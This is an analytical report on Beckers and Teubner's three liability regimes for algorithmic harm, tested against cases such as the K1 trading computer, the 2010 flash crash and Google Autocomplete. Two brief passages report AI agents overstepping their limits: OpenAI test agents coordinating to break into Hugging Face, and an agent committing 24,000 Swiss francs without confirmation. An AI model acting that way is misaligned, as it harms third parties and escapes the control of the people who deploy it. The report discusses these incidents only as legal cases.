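# Beckers and Teubner on Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct: Three Liability Regimes and How to Apply Them

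## The question: one liability rule for AI, many, or three

Liability law decides who pays when someone suffers harm. It developed around people and their property, and it is hard to apply to software that makes its own decisions, because such software can cause a loss that no human chose or foresaw and that no extra care would have prevented. Some legal scholars want one liability rule for all such software, while others want a separate rule for each industry that uses it. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, reject both approaches and propose three rules, each for a different setting in which algorithms do harm.

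Anna Beckers teaches private law at Maastricht University, and Gunther Teubner is an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt. Their article appeared in a special issue of the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, part of a series on the digital public sphere. It builds on their book, *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, which they date to 2021 but Maastricht University's catalogue lists under January 2022.

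Beckers and Teubner close the article by claiming that liability law helps to form a "digital constitution", roughly the basic norms that settle which digital actors the law recognises, who carries the risk of their behaviour and which rights people keep against them. Administrative agencies and law enforcement use algorithms too, so they suggest that the three rules could also cover public authorities, once the law on state liability is adapted.

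### Liability terms and the responsibility gap

The ordinary ground for a claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist. Strict liability needs no proof that anyone acted wrongly. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however sound the cage was. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, such as a kettle whose bad wiring sets fire to a kitchen. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong committed by another acting on their behalf, so a courier company pays when its driver carelessly knocks down a garden wall. An e-person would be an algorithm that the law treats as a full person, with its own assets and debts. The closest everyday parallel is a limited company that runs a café and pays a scalded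 customer from its own bank account.

A responsibility gap opens when an algorithm's decision causes harm and existing law holds nobody liable. Suppose a clinic's booking software, properly built and supervised, moves an urgent appointment to the following month for reasons no engineer can reconstruct. Nobody was careless, and the patient may not be able to prove a defect. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone the law recognises as an actor, and strict liability covers only activities the law has already singled out. The patient therefore bears the loss. Beckers and Teubner find three such gaps, which they illustrate with an investment program that lost a client's money, false accusations made jointly by journalists and software, and a market crash caused by interacting trading algorithms.

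Not everyone accepts that there is a gap. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, argued that it is always possible in theory to identify a person who might be responsible, even if the litigation is slow and expensive. In a new study under the same title, Bertolini (2025) adds that if somebody invented a time machine overnight and it injured its user the next day, a judge could still apply the general law of negligence.

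The dispute is narrower than it looks. A judge could apply negligence even to a time machine but still find that everyone took care. The claimant would then lose, and Beckers and Teubner call this result a gap. Bertolini concedes that the flexibility of general rules makes outcomes unpredictable.

### Three uniform answers

One way to cover every case is to treat the algorithm as a tool and make its operator strictly liable for whatever it does. Beckers and Teubner cite Bertolini and Christiane Wendehorst, another scholar of European private law, as proponents. Beckers and Teubner mainly object that the rule is unfair to the operator, who does not always create the risk that materialises. Programmers, producers and sometimes a whole industry create risks too. They also object that strict liability puts algorithms in the same class as dangerous installations and so ignores what is new about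 algorithms, their capacity to decide. A strictly liable investment adviser, for example, would owe compensation for every automated trade that lost money, even if the trade was lawful, and they expect this to lead to a flood of claims.

Beckers and Teubner present Ryan Abbott, Anat Lior and Jacob Turner as proponents of a different answer, which treats the algorithm as an agent and makes the person it works for vicariously liable. Lior's 2020 article draws the analogy with *respondeat superior*, the common-law doctrine that makes employers answer for their employees. Beckers and Teubner object least to this view, because they adopt it themselves for digital assistance, where a person delegates a task to an algorithm. But they resist extending it to everything else. Vicarious liability requires an agent to whom the wrong can be attributed, and they think that "only very few situations" involve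 an algorithm acting in isolation. More often, they say, the harm comes from humans and algorithms acting as a group, or from a whole network of programs. They give no figures for this. If delegation to a single system turned out to be the usual case, one vicarious rule would cover most of the field.

The boldest answer makes the algorithm itself liable. Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asked whether an AI could become a legal person. The question was then "only theoretical", since no program had capacities that would justify serious inquiry by a court. One of Solum's two thought experiments, as *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* recounts, concerned what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing property for others. The idea was later applied to accidents. Beckers and Teubner also cite Alicia Lai, who in 2021 presented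 corporate personhood for AI as a reform of accident law. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to explore electronic personhood for the most sophisticated robots.

Beckers and Teubner reply that full personhood makes sense only for algorithms that pursue interests of their own, which they regard as a possible future development. In a digital hybrid, humans and algorithms work so closely that only the group can be said to have decided, so there is no individual wrongdoer to be given personhood. The problem is worse when many programs interact, because a claimant who may sue any e-person still has to find out which one did the damage. There is also no point in suing an e-person that has no money. Bertolini considers the idea more dispassionately, comparing it to the legal personality of companies, a technical device to be judged by its usefulness. Bertolini concludes that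 strict liability and insurance work better for any technology now foreseeable.

Beckers and Teubner concede that a uniform regime has one advantage, its flexibility when technical change brings new risks. A rule that covers every algorithm would also cover new ones.

### Separate rules for each industry

Beckers and Teubner grant that a sectoral approach, with separate rules for each kind of algorithm, lets lawmakers rely on experience with existing liability law and adapt more closely to technical and social developments. But they object that the work never ends, and ask whether lawnmowers, smart kitchen appliances and surgical robots each really need a liability regime. They would rather abstract a few typical risks from the detail.

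They also distrust the legislative process, because they expect legislators to write rules for whatever harm is politically "hot" and those rules to depend on each industry's lobbying power. Equal cases will then receive unequal treatment. For example, carmakers could face strict liability while hospital patients remain unprotected from algorithmic errors. Such a law would breach technology neutrality, the principle that the law should not burden one technology more heavily than another that does the same job.

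The prediction about lobbying is plausible, though Beckers and Teubner name no statute that lobbying has distorted in this way. Their own scheme faces the same danger, because its third rule depends on a regulator to decide which firms pay into a compensation fund, and firms will lobby regulators as readily as parliaments.

The argument from equal treatment is weaker, because it depends on which cases count as equal. Bertolini points out that legal systems already have separate rules for medical malpractice, road accidents and financial intermediaries, because policymakers want different incentives in each field. If hospitals and motorists face different liability when humans make the mistakes, it is hard to see why the difference becomes arbitrary when an algorithm makes them. Beckers and Teubner partly accept this. They allow departures from neutrality for overriding reasons of policy,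 and they quote Pinchas Huberman, who commented on their paper, on the "industry-specific goals" that liability may serve. Their remaining disagreement with supporters of sectoral rules is mostly about who has to justify an exception.

A liability rule written to apply equally to everything may not be used equally in practice. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985 applied to all products, yet most lawsuits under it were in four fields. Bertolini explains this by incentives: people do not sue when the trial costs more than the claim is worth, or they sue under some other law. Bertolini's earlier study reports that courts decided about a fifth of some 798 cases in an official evaluation on a different legal basis. This counts against a single rule for everything and also raises doubts about any general scheme, including one with three parts.

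Some readers place the three regimes on the sectoral side. In a favourable 2023 review in the European Review of Private Law, García-Micó describes the book's proposal as "a sectorial approach" that takes the three settings as its reference. The word fits only loosely, because the settings cut across industries and a bank may operate in all three.

### What the supposed uniform camp proposes

Beckers and Teubner want a middle course between uniform strict liability and sectoral rules, but they use the same work, Bertolini's 2020 study, to represent both. It is an odd example of uniform strict liability, because Bertolini writes in it that the regulation of AI, including liability rules, "cannot be single and unitary", and recommends considering classes of application one at a time. When Beckers and Teubner attack sectoral rules, they take the phrase "ad hoc regulations" from the same study.

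Bertolini's approach applies the same method to each class of application, but the results differ. The lawmaker identifies the party best able to control and manage the risk and, where reform is necessary, makes that party strictly liable and directs all claims to it. Industrial robots need no new rule, because injured workers can already turn to their employer and workplace insurance. The liable party might be the operator for drones and the owner or producer for driverless cars. The approach also weakens the objection that it would require endless legislation, since only technologies that raise serious social concerns and fit badly into existing law would get their own rule.

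Bertolini's 2025 study, which the European Parliament published that July, comes closer to a general rule. It recommends strict liability across the EU for high-risk AI systems and treats the categories in the EU's AI Act as a workable way to identify them. A single operator, whoever controls the system and profits from its use, would be liable, with *force majeure* (an overwhelming external event) as the only excuse. Bertolini opposes a second, milder regime for all other AI, a category so broad that it would include a smart toothbrush. Bertolini still considers separate rules for each class of application better in principle, but admits that many separate statutes take time and money.

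The case for a single defendant rests on uncertainty about causes. Bertolini imagines a man without arms who drives with an AI-controlled prosthesis, leaves the road and dies. He may have steered badly, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, a technician may have serviced it poorly, or the man may have missed the service appointment. Joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one of several liable parties, does not help, because the court must already know that each party is liable. If they all had to pay regardless, each would insure against the same accident. Bertolini argues that it is cheaper for one party to pay at once and then recover from the others.

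Letting the operator pay first and recover from the programmer later answers much of the objection about fairness, because the operator does not end up bearing the risks that the programmer created. Beckers and Teubner use the same approach for hybrids, where the producer usually pays first. But an operator who sues the programmer must still untangle the causes that would have defeated the victim's claim, although a business with contracts and insurance is better placed to try.

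Wendehorst does not propose a single rule either. She would reserve strict liability for physical harm, in which she includes damage to data and recognised psychological illness, and would require some breach or faulty performance for liability for purely financial loss. The investment case would therefore fall outside strict liability, so the warning about floodgates does not apply to her position. In later work she treats liability for violations of fundamental rights as a separate and largely unexplored problem.

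The article's arguments against a single rule that covers every case vary in strength. Personhood and vicarious liability both fail where nobody can tell which algorithm acted wrongly, so neither could serve as the only rule. Strict liability avoids that problem as long as only one system is involved, since its operator pays whether the error was human or mechanical. Beckers and Teubner show that strict liability has drawbacks in such cases, which recourse or a narrower scope would reduce, but they do not refute it. Strict liability can also fail to identify a defendant, but only where many operators' systems interact, because the claimant must still show whose system caused the loss. Bertolini mentions high-frequency trading as a candidate for a dedicated rule.

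The drawbacks of a single rule have to be weighed against those of three. Bertolini argues that overlapping regimes make litigation more expensive because the parties must first dispute who is liable and under which rule. Beckers and Teubner do not estimate that expense. Under their scheme, a claimant must establish which of the three settings the harm arose in, which determines whether the user, the producer or a fund pays.

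## Sorting a case: assistance, hybrid or interconnectivity

### From machine behaviour to social settings

The three settings build on a classification that scientists made for a different purpose. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) called for a field of research that would study machines roughly as biologists study animals, by observing their behaviour. It divided existing work into studies of individual machines, collectives of machines, and hybrid systems in which machines and humans interact.

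Beckers and Teubner think this is highly relevant to liability, but they reject deriving a liability rule directly from it as a "technology-determinist short circuit". They argue that whether a program counts as a tool or an actor depends on how people use it and what they expect of it, not on its technical properties alone. One broker might consult a share-price forecasting program as a reference, while another might let the same program run a client's account.

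Beckers and Teubner therefore place the socio-digital institution between the technology and the law. A socio-digital institution is a settled set of social expectations about how algorithms behave in a given kind of setting. Expectations become settled once people can assume that others share them. For instance, clients expect a human agent to follow instructions and take care, and they may come to expect the same of a trading program. Beckers and Teubner say courts can work with such expectations because social norms have the same if-then form as legal rules.

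Individual machine behaviour corresponds to digital assistance, where the danger is that the user can no longer control the algorithm's decisions. Hybrid behaviour corresponds to the digital hybrid, where the danger is that nobody can trace a group decision back to any one member. Collective behaviour corresponds to digital interconnectivity, where the danger is that many algorithms affect one another and harm people who have dealt with none of them.

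The scientific classification supports this less than it seems to. Rahwan and colleagues describe the individual, the collective and the hybrid as "scales of inquiry", levels at which a researcher can study a system, and the same technology can appear at more than one. Driverless cars appear at all three. One study might compare how different cars overtake, another might examine a fully autonomous transport system, and another might look at streets that the cars share with human drivers. Trading programs appear under both collective behaviour, with flash crashes as an example, and hybrid behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues add that most AI systems operate alongside humans in complex hybrid systems, so most cases would be hybrids in their sense. They also deny that studying machines as actors makes the machines responsible, pointing out that an owner is responsible if their dog bites a passer-by.

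Beckers and Teubner can reply that social expectations determine which category a case falls into. Their scheme then depends on how a court finds out what those expectations are. They offer sociological theory, and say that the main job of the social sciences is to interpret socio-digital institutions, with research into existing norms as only part of it. This gives little help to a judge who wants to know what the public expects of a particular system. They also call interconnectivity "a purely technological matter", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that technology alone determines nothing.

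### The order of the tests

The three regimes apply in a fixed order, and each is open only when the one before it does not fit. In their discussion of the investment case, Beckers and Teubner also put an ordinary legal question ahead of all three. As a procedure, the scheme looks like this:

1. Did a person or company break a duty of their own? If the claimant can prove it, existing law already provides a defendant.
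2. If not, did someone delegate a task to an identifiable algorithm that had to make its own decisions? The algorithm's act must breach a duty in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs) and must cause the loss, and it must be one that no programmer could foresee or explain. The case is then one of digital assistance.
3. If not, did humans and algorithms work so closely together that nobody can attribute the unlawful decision to either? The claimant need not trace the loss to any one member's act, but must prove that the joint decision caused it. The case is then a digital hybrid.
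4. If not, did interconnected algorithms together cause the loss, through decisions that breach a legal duty? The case is then one of digital interconnectivity.

If the answer is no throughout, the victim bears the loss.

Whether a case counts as a hybrid depends partly on missing evidence. Suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic program in the same way, and each misses a tumour. One has records showing that the program missed it, so the case is digital assistance. The other keeps no records, so nobody can separate the doctor's judgement from the program's output, and the case is a hybrid. Patients expected the same thing in both hospitals, but the cases are classified differently because of the records. A firm that knows this can influence the classification by choosing what to record.

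The condition about programmers causes a similar problem. Read literally, it excludes a case from digital assistance if an engineer can explain the mistake afterwards, even though the victim has lost just as much. Beckers and Teubner keep product liability in force and presumably expect it to cover such cases, but a mistake that an engineer can explain is not always a product defect.

### The K1 trading computer

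In Beckers and Teubner's first case, a Hong Kong investor, Li Ki-kan, claims $23 million from a broker named Costa after a computer called K1 lost money on US stock futures. They treat K1's stop-loss order, an order to sell at a preset level to limit losses when prices fall, as the unlawful decision. They classify the case as digital assistance because Costa had delegated the management of the portfolio to K1.

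The real dispute was between two companies and went to the English High Court. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), a law firm's account based on the parties' pleadings, describes how Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed in 2017 to run an account for Li's company, VWM, without human intervention in the trading. Trading began that December. VWM's notional investment peaked at $2.5 billion, and VWM lost about $22 million. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for misrepresentation, saying that it had invested because of false statements about what K1 could do.

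Most of the money was lost on one day, 14 February 2018. According to a Bloomberg report in the magazine Financial Advisor, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500, a leading US share index, that morning. Inflation figures then sent the market down, the fall triggered a stop-loss at 1.4%, and the fund lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. Li's lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate", and the parties disagreed about who was supposed to choose it. Li claimed that Costa had promised that K1 would use its own learning to set a suitable level each day. Costa denied this and claimed to have told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose firm 42.cx built the software, said that K1 was not designed to decide stop-losses. It produced signals about investors' mood, and according to Financial Advisor, Mattes said that Tyndaris decided whether and how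 to act on them.

The classification depends on who chose the threshold. If K1 chose it, the case is digital assistance, as Beckers and Teubner say. If someone at Tyndaris chose it, a human made the decision they call unlawful, and a court would ask whether that person took reasonable care. The case would not be a hybrid either, because K1's choice of trade and the human choice of threshold are easy to tell apart. Even on Li's version of events, the sale can be explained, since the position closed because the price fell by 1.4%. The choice of 1.4% might have been inexplicable, but the published accounts do not show that it was.

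No court resolved any of this because the parties settled in May 2020, shortly before the planned trial (Collyer Bristow, *How has AI impacted litigation?*, 2025). The case is weak evidence of a responsibility gap, since VWM had an ordinary claim for misrepresentation that did not depend on K1's legal status. Beckers and Teubner say that their rule matters only if the investor cannot prove a breach by the broker. Their K1 case works as a hypothetical about a manager who described the system honestly and supervised it well, which VWM disputed.

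### The invented newsroom

Beckers and Teubner's Panama Papers case is fictitious but borrows from the real investigation, in which an international consortium of journalists used software to search a mass of documents for illegal tax practices. In their version, the software marks, categorises and selects documents, the journalists review them, and the investigation accuses people who did nothing wrong. The software worked as programmed and the journalists were diligent. Nobody can find a single wrongful act, so the case is a hybrid.

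A real claimant would have to prove what Beckers and Teubner are free to assume. The journalists delegated the selection of documents to an identifiable program. If the program had confused two companies with similar names, a court could attribute that mistake to it and treat the case as digital assistance. An editor also decided to publish, and a court might consider only that decision.

The group's degree of organisation should separate a hybrid from ordinary delegation. Beckers and Teubner describe a range from brief interactions through loose networks to associations with their own division of labour, pooled resources and allocated powers. People attribute the decision to the group itself only in the most tightly organised groups. Beckers and Teubner do not say how much organisation is enough, and an invented case cannot show where courts would draw the line or how often they would need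 to.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that October. In the passages that TraderPlanet quotes, the sequence begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it already owned.

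The fund used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the fund had made one sale of similar size in the preceding twelve months, but with an algorithm that took price and time into account. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, calls "hot potato volume" in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. This volume looked like demand, and because the fund's algorithm sold in proportion to volume, it sold faster. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny or less.

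The regulators did not name the fund. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that other reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

Police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, in April 2015 for spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Sarao did this over five years with a self-designed program, according to The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year*. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, reports Dechert (2020), the law firm that defended him. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago imposed a year of home confinement but no prison time beyond the four months already served. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash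 crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that the trades "may have contributed" to the crash. Beckers and Teubner go further and write that the investigation showed that spoofing "ultimately triggered the crash". The regulators' account, published more than four years before the arrest, attributes the spiral to the market's inability to absorb the mutual fund's order.

Sarao plainly broke a duty, so a victim could try an ordinary claim, but would have to show how much of the loss Sarao's orders caused. The mutual fund delegated its sale to an identifiable algorithm, but that algorithm followed a fixed formula, and selling is lawful. At most, a victim could accuse the fund's staff of carelessly ignoring price and time. The high-frequency programs each did what their owners intended. Most of the loss must therefore be tested for interconnectivity, which is where Beckers and Teubner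 place it.

Under footnote 40, a case belongs to digital assistance or to hybrids if legal analysis "identifies a human involvement". Taken literally, this would empty the interconnectivity class and exclude even the flash crash, because people write, own and switch on every trading program, and a human fraud was one of the suspected triggers of the crash. Beckers and Teubner apply a narrower idea when they discuss the crash itself. They treat Sarao as an external trigger and find the immediate cause in operations too fast for any human to interrupt. The footnote would be better if it used the test of whether a person could have stepped in between the trigger and the loss. That test would keep the flash crash in the class, but the footnote does not state it and refers readers to the book for more on the boundaries.

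The difference between a hybrid and pure interconnectivity may be one of degree. *Human-machine social systems* (2024) treats people and machines as members of one complex system, whose collective results cannot always be deduced from each member's behavior. That describes a market of traders and trading programs quite well, and it leaves no obvious point where a hybrid becomes pure interconnectivity.

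The requirement of a legal breach is harder to fix. Beckers and Teubner include it so that people cannot claim for ordinary market volatility. Yet they introduce this gap as one where algorithms "act correctly individually" and cause damage by reinforcing one another. The breach that prosecutors established in the 2010 flash crash was committed by a human, Sarao. The crash could therefore fail the test it is supposed to illustrate, unless some market rule forbids the combined effect even when each program obeys the rules on its own.

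### Google Autocomplete and the cost of disagreement

Even sympathetic readers can classify a system differently from Beckers and Teubner. García-Micó gives Google Autocomplete, which suggests endings for a search as the user types, as the example of interconnectivity, where interconnected algorithms reach unexplainable results and the people affected have no say. Beckers and Teubner mention it near the end of their article as a digital assistant that can violate fundamental rights.

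Beckers and Teubner's answer fits their own order of tests better than García-Micó's does. Google delegates the task of suggesting searches to a system that it runs, so the inquiry can stop at digital assistance. García-Micó's choice of interconnectivity is understandable, since someone whose name appears beside a false accusation cannot tell which algorithm put it there and has no relationship with any of them. But the classification determines whether Google or an industry fund pays, so opposing lawyers will disagree about it more than a friendly reviewer did.

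The victim is likely to bear much of the burden of that disagreement, at least at first. To reach the fund, the victim has to show that neither of the earlier regimes applies, which means proving negatives about systems whose records the defendants hold. The defendants also have reasons to classify the case differently. A user would rather call it a hybrid, because the producer then normally pays first, while the producer would rather call it delegation. Both would be happy with interconnectivity. The victim can plead every class in the alternative, but only by suing several parties and probably losing to some of them. VWM could afford two years of argument over K1, but a patient with a missed diagnosis usually could not.

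One remedy would be to presume digital assistance whenever a single identifiable firm ran the algorithm, and make that firm prove otherwise. Beckers and Teubner do not propose this in the article, though it fits the order of their tests. English law offers another way to reduce argument over classification. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* discusses a 2026 statement on the principle of material contribution by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology. Where several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, it may be enough to show that one party's breach contributed materially, even if the harm did not depend on that breach alone. A court using this principle need not decide whether the parties formed a hybrid. But the principle applies only to parties who breached a duty, so it does not close the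 responsibility gap.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI liability enters the real world*, a commentary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, describes one agent acting without direct human instruction. But METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

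Beckers and Teubner published their article three years before the incident, so the following application of their scheme is this report's own.

California's allegation concerns OpenAI's own conduct. If the state proves it, the case does not need to be sorted, and the same would be true of a negligence claim by Hugging Face. Penningtons Manches Cooper expects English judges to look at the company's own conduct too, asking about duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. The three regimes would matter if OpenAI showed that it had taken proper care and that nobody could have foreseen the attack. That defence would help a claimant under the scheme, because an unforeseeable decision is one of the conditions for digital assistance.

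On a literal reading, the case then looks like interconnectivity. Hundreds of algorithms influenced one another, no human took part in the attack, and it may be impossible to say which agent did the damage. Beckers and Teubner distinguish interconnectivity from assistance by whether one responsible algorithm can be identified. An industry fund would then compensate Hugging Face, and OpenAI's competitors would contribute to that fund.

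That result is hard to defend. Identifying the algorithm matters in digital assistance because it leads to the person who delegated the task, and here every agent leads to OpenAI. An employer is still liable even if nobody can tell which of its employees broke the window. The agents also weren't a swarm in Beckers and Teubner's sense, because a swarm arises from chance encounters and one company had set all these agents to work. The case fits better under digital assistance, with the test changed to require an identifiable user instead of an identifiable algorithm. The class would then be the same whether one agent attacked or 700 did. Interconnectivity would be reserved for cases in which several companies' agents combine and nobody can tell whose agents caused the loss.

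## Applying the three rules: who pays, and how much

### Digital assistance: the user pays alone

Principal-agent liability, the rule for digital assistance, applies when an algorithm breaches a duty in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain. Beckers and Teubner hold only the user liable for the resulting loss. Ordinary contract and tort principles determine the amount, which can include purely financial loss as well as injury and property damage.

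In an invented example, a fund manager lets a program run a client's account under a contract that caps its holding in one share index at $100 million. The program buys $250 million, the index falls 8%, and the client loses $20 million. The manager is liable because the program broke the cap, but probably for only $12 million. Contract damages normally put the client in the position that proper performance would have, and a program that bought up to the cap would still have lost $8 million. Suppose instead that the contract had no cap and the program took a risk that a careful manager might also have taken. The client again loses $20 million but recovers nothing, because nobody breached a duty. Under the uniform strict liability that Beckers and Teubner oppose, the manager would owe $20 million in both cases.

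The cap makes the breach easy to see. Without a cap, a court needs a standard for judging the trade, and the rule leaves open whether to compare the program with a careful human or with a good program. A court using the human standard would excuse mistakes that any competent program avoids, but it might condemn trades that every human manager would have made if it used the program standard instead.

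The requirement of a breach limits the cost of covering purely financial loss. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), reaches a similar result by considering insurance. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, because insurers can spread that risk. Logue would mostly leave financial advice to existing duties of care and loyalty, because a falling market hurts many clients at once and the adviser cannot control it. The principal-agent rule gives less protection to people who have no contract with the user. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a rule that follows established principles would keep those restrictions.

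Beckers and Teubner make the user alone pay because the user chose to delegate the task to the algorithm and so accepted the risk of its decisions. Their own objection to strict liability, that it burdens operators with risks others created, seems to apply here too. They reply that each actor should bear only the risks it has taken on. The user is liable for the risk of delegating, while product liability still covers the risks of programming, manufacturing and monitoring.

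This works when the loss comes from a defect. But Beckers and Teubner say that product liability leaves considerable gaps, and their rule makes the user liable for exactly those errors that no programmer could foresee or explain. The user is usually no better able than the maker to prevent them. Unlike the rule for hybrids, the rule for assistance doesn't let a defendant recover from other participants. The fund manager's chance of recovering the $12 million would depend mostly on the warranties in its software contract.

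The unfairness is plainer when the user is a consumer. Vladeck (2014), an American legal scholar, imagines a driverless car instructed to put avoiding people above everything else. A pedestrian darts into the road, and the car brakes gently and hits her, but nobody can find a defect. If its braking breached a duty, principal-agent liability would make the person using the car pay. Vladeck thinks it unfair to charge the owner, whose conduct had nothing to do with the accident, when the manufacturer can build the cost into the price. Vladeck concedes that compulsory insurance for owners might be simpler if such accidents are rare enough.

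Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also moves liability away from the user, by comparing an AI agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor sets the goal but not the method, and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Yao applies this to a case The New York Times reported in March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao would consider holding the developer, tool provider or deployer liable if the system could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

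One weakness of the analogy is that an agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued, so Yao has to put the developer in the contractor's place. Applying it would also give users a reason to supervise less, although Yao would reduce this effect by holding users partly at fault if they knowingly gave an agent blanket authority. User-only liability is easier to defend for the fund manager than for the owner of a car, because the manager chose the program, earns fees from it and can buy insurance.

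### Digital hybrids: the group decides and its members pay

Enterprise liability covers loss from an unlawful decision by a hybrid of humans and machines when nobody can attribute the decision to either the humans or the machines. Producers, programmers, traders (presumably the firms that sell the software) and the humans in the hybrid are liable. The producer normally pays first and then recovers from the others according to their network shares, which depend on how much they benefit economically from the hybrid and how much control they have over it.

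Suppose, again with invented figures, that a newsroom and its software jointly produce a false accusation that costs a company $1 million. The producer has 20% of the benefit and 60% of the control, the news organisation has 70% of the benefit and 30% of the control, and the trader has 10% of each. A simple formula for each party's share of the liability is *w* × benefit + (1 − *w*) × control, where *w* is the weight given to benefit. Beckers and Teubner do not fix *w*, or say whether to add the two criteria or combine them in some other way.

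| How benefit and control combine | Producer | News organisation | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | $400,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Benefit counts three times as much | $300,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Control counts three times as much | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Multiply the two, then rescale to 100% | $353,000 | $618,000 | $29,000 |

Changing the weights moves up to $200,000 between the producer and the news organisation, and multiplying cuts the trader's bill by about 70%. The inputs are also disputable. The newsroom's benefit might mean the revenue from one story or the value of its reputation, and it is unclear how much control a producer keeps after selling the software. The rule also makes the journalists liable. An employed reporter may have real control over a story but little economic benefit from it, so the reporter's share depends heavily on the weight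 given to control.

The victim can ignore these disputes if someone else pays the whole sum first, but Beckers and Teubner are inconsistent about who that is. They first make each participant liable for its own share, except in networks that one company coordinates by contract, where that company has primary liability. The rule they then set out makes the producer the primary target, even without central coordination. When they apply it to the newsroom, the victim may sue either the controlling news organisation or the producer. In their companion article, *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations* (2023), they ask whether accountability for hybrids will be centralised or distributed. García-Micó reads the book as targeting the operator that has control and benefits most, usually the manufacturer. In the example above, the operator and the manufacturer are different firms.

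The choice between separate and primary liability matters when a defendant cannot pay. With equal weights and separate liability, a bankrupt trader leaves the victim $100,000 short. If the producer has primary liability, the producer bears that loss. Victims are better off with a single first defendant. In journalism, though, the news organisation seems a better choice for that role than the producer, since it published the accusation and the victim already knows its name.

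### Market shares, enterprises and concerted action in American law

Beckers and Teubner compare network shares to market-share liability, which comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court ruled four to three that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

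Market shares are justified as estimates of the harm each company caused, but network shares, which are based on benefit and control, don't estimate this. A company with 30% of sales probably caused about 30% of the injuries, so over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills did. The Supreme Court of California was also choosing between an innocent plaintiff and companies she accused of negligence, whereas everyone in a hybrid may have been careful. But the dissenting judges' objection, that a company might pay when it probably had nothing to do with the injury, is weaker against a hybrid, because all its members took part. The imprecision of network shares doesn't rule them out either, since juries, as the court pointed out, already divide fault between parties without mathematical precision.

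The name "enterprise liability" is more misleading. Beckers and Teubner say they modelled their rule on the American doctrine of that name and on German *Gesamthandshaftung*, the liability of people who hold assets jointly. The American term has several meanings, and none matches the rule for hybrids. One comes from *Hall v. Du Pont*, a 1972 federal case in which blasting caps had injured 13 children in 12 separate explosions. Six manufacturers, almost the whole American industry, had followed a common safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, the manufacturers would have to disprove causation. Sindell relied on the same theory, but the California court preferred to call it "industry-wide" liability and refused to extend it to 200 drug companies that the government closely regulated.

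Recent American writing uses "enterprise liability" to mean strict liability of a business. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports a mainstream view that commercial distributors of AI should bear the full cost of injuries because victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld thinks the mainstream theory is biased towards this result. Logue uses the term for a no-fault scheme for physical injuries. Beckers and Teubner require an unlawful group decision, but neither of these versions does.

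Beckers and Teubner cite Vladeck in support of network liability, but his proposal differs from theirs. Vladeck adapts "common enterprise" liability, under which each of several related companies may have to pay for what the others did. For driverless cars, the companies that design, program and build the car and its parts would be jointly and strictly liable when nobody can assign fault. There would be no wrongdoers, and the victim would not have to work out who did what. In a footnote, Vladeck applies the phrase "enterprise liability" to a compensation fund for children injured by vaccines, which is closer to the third of Beckers and Teubner's regimes than to the second.

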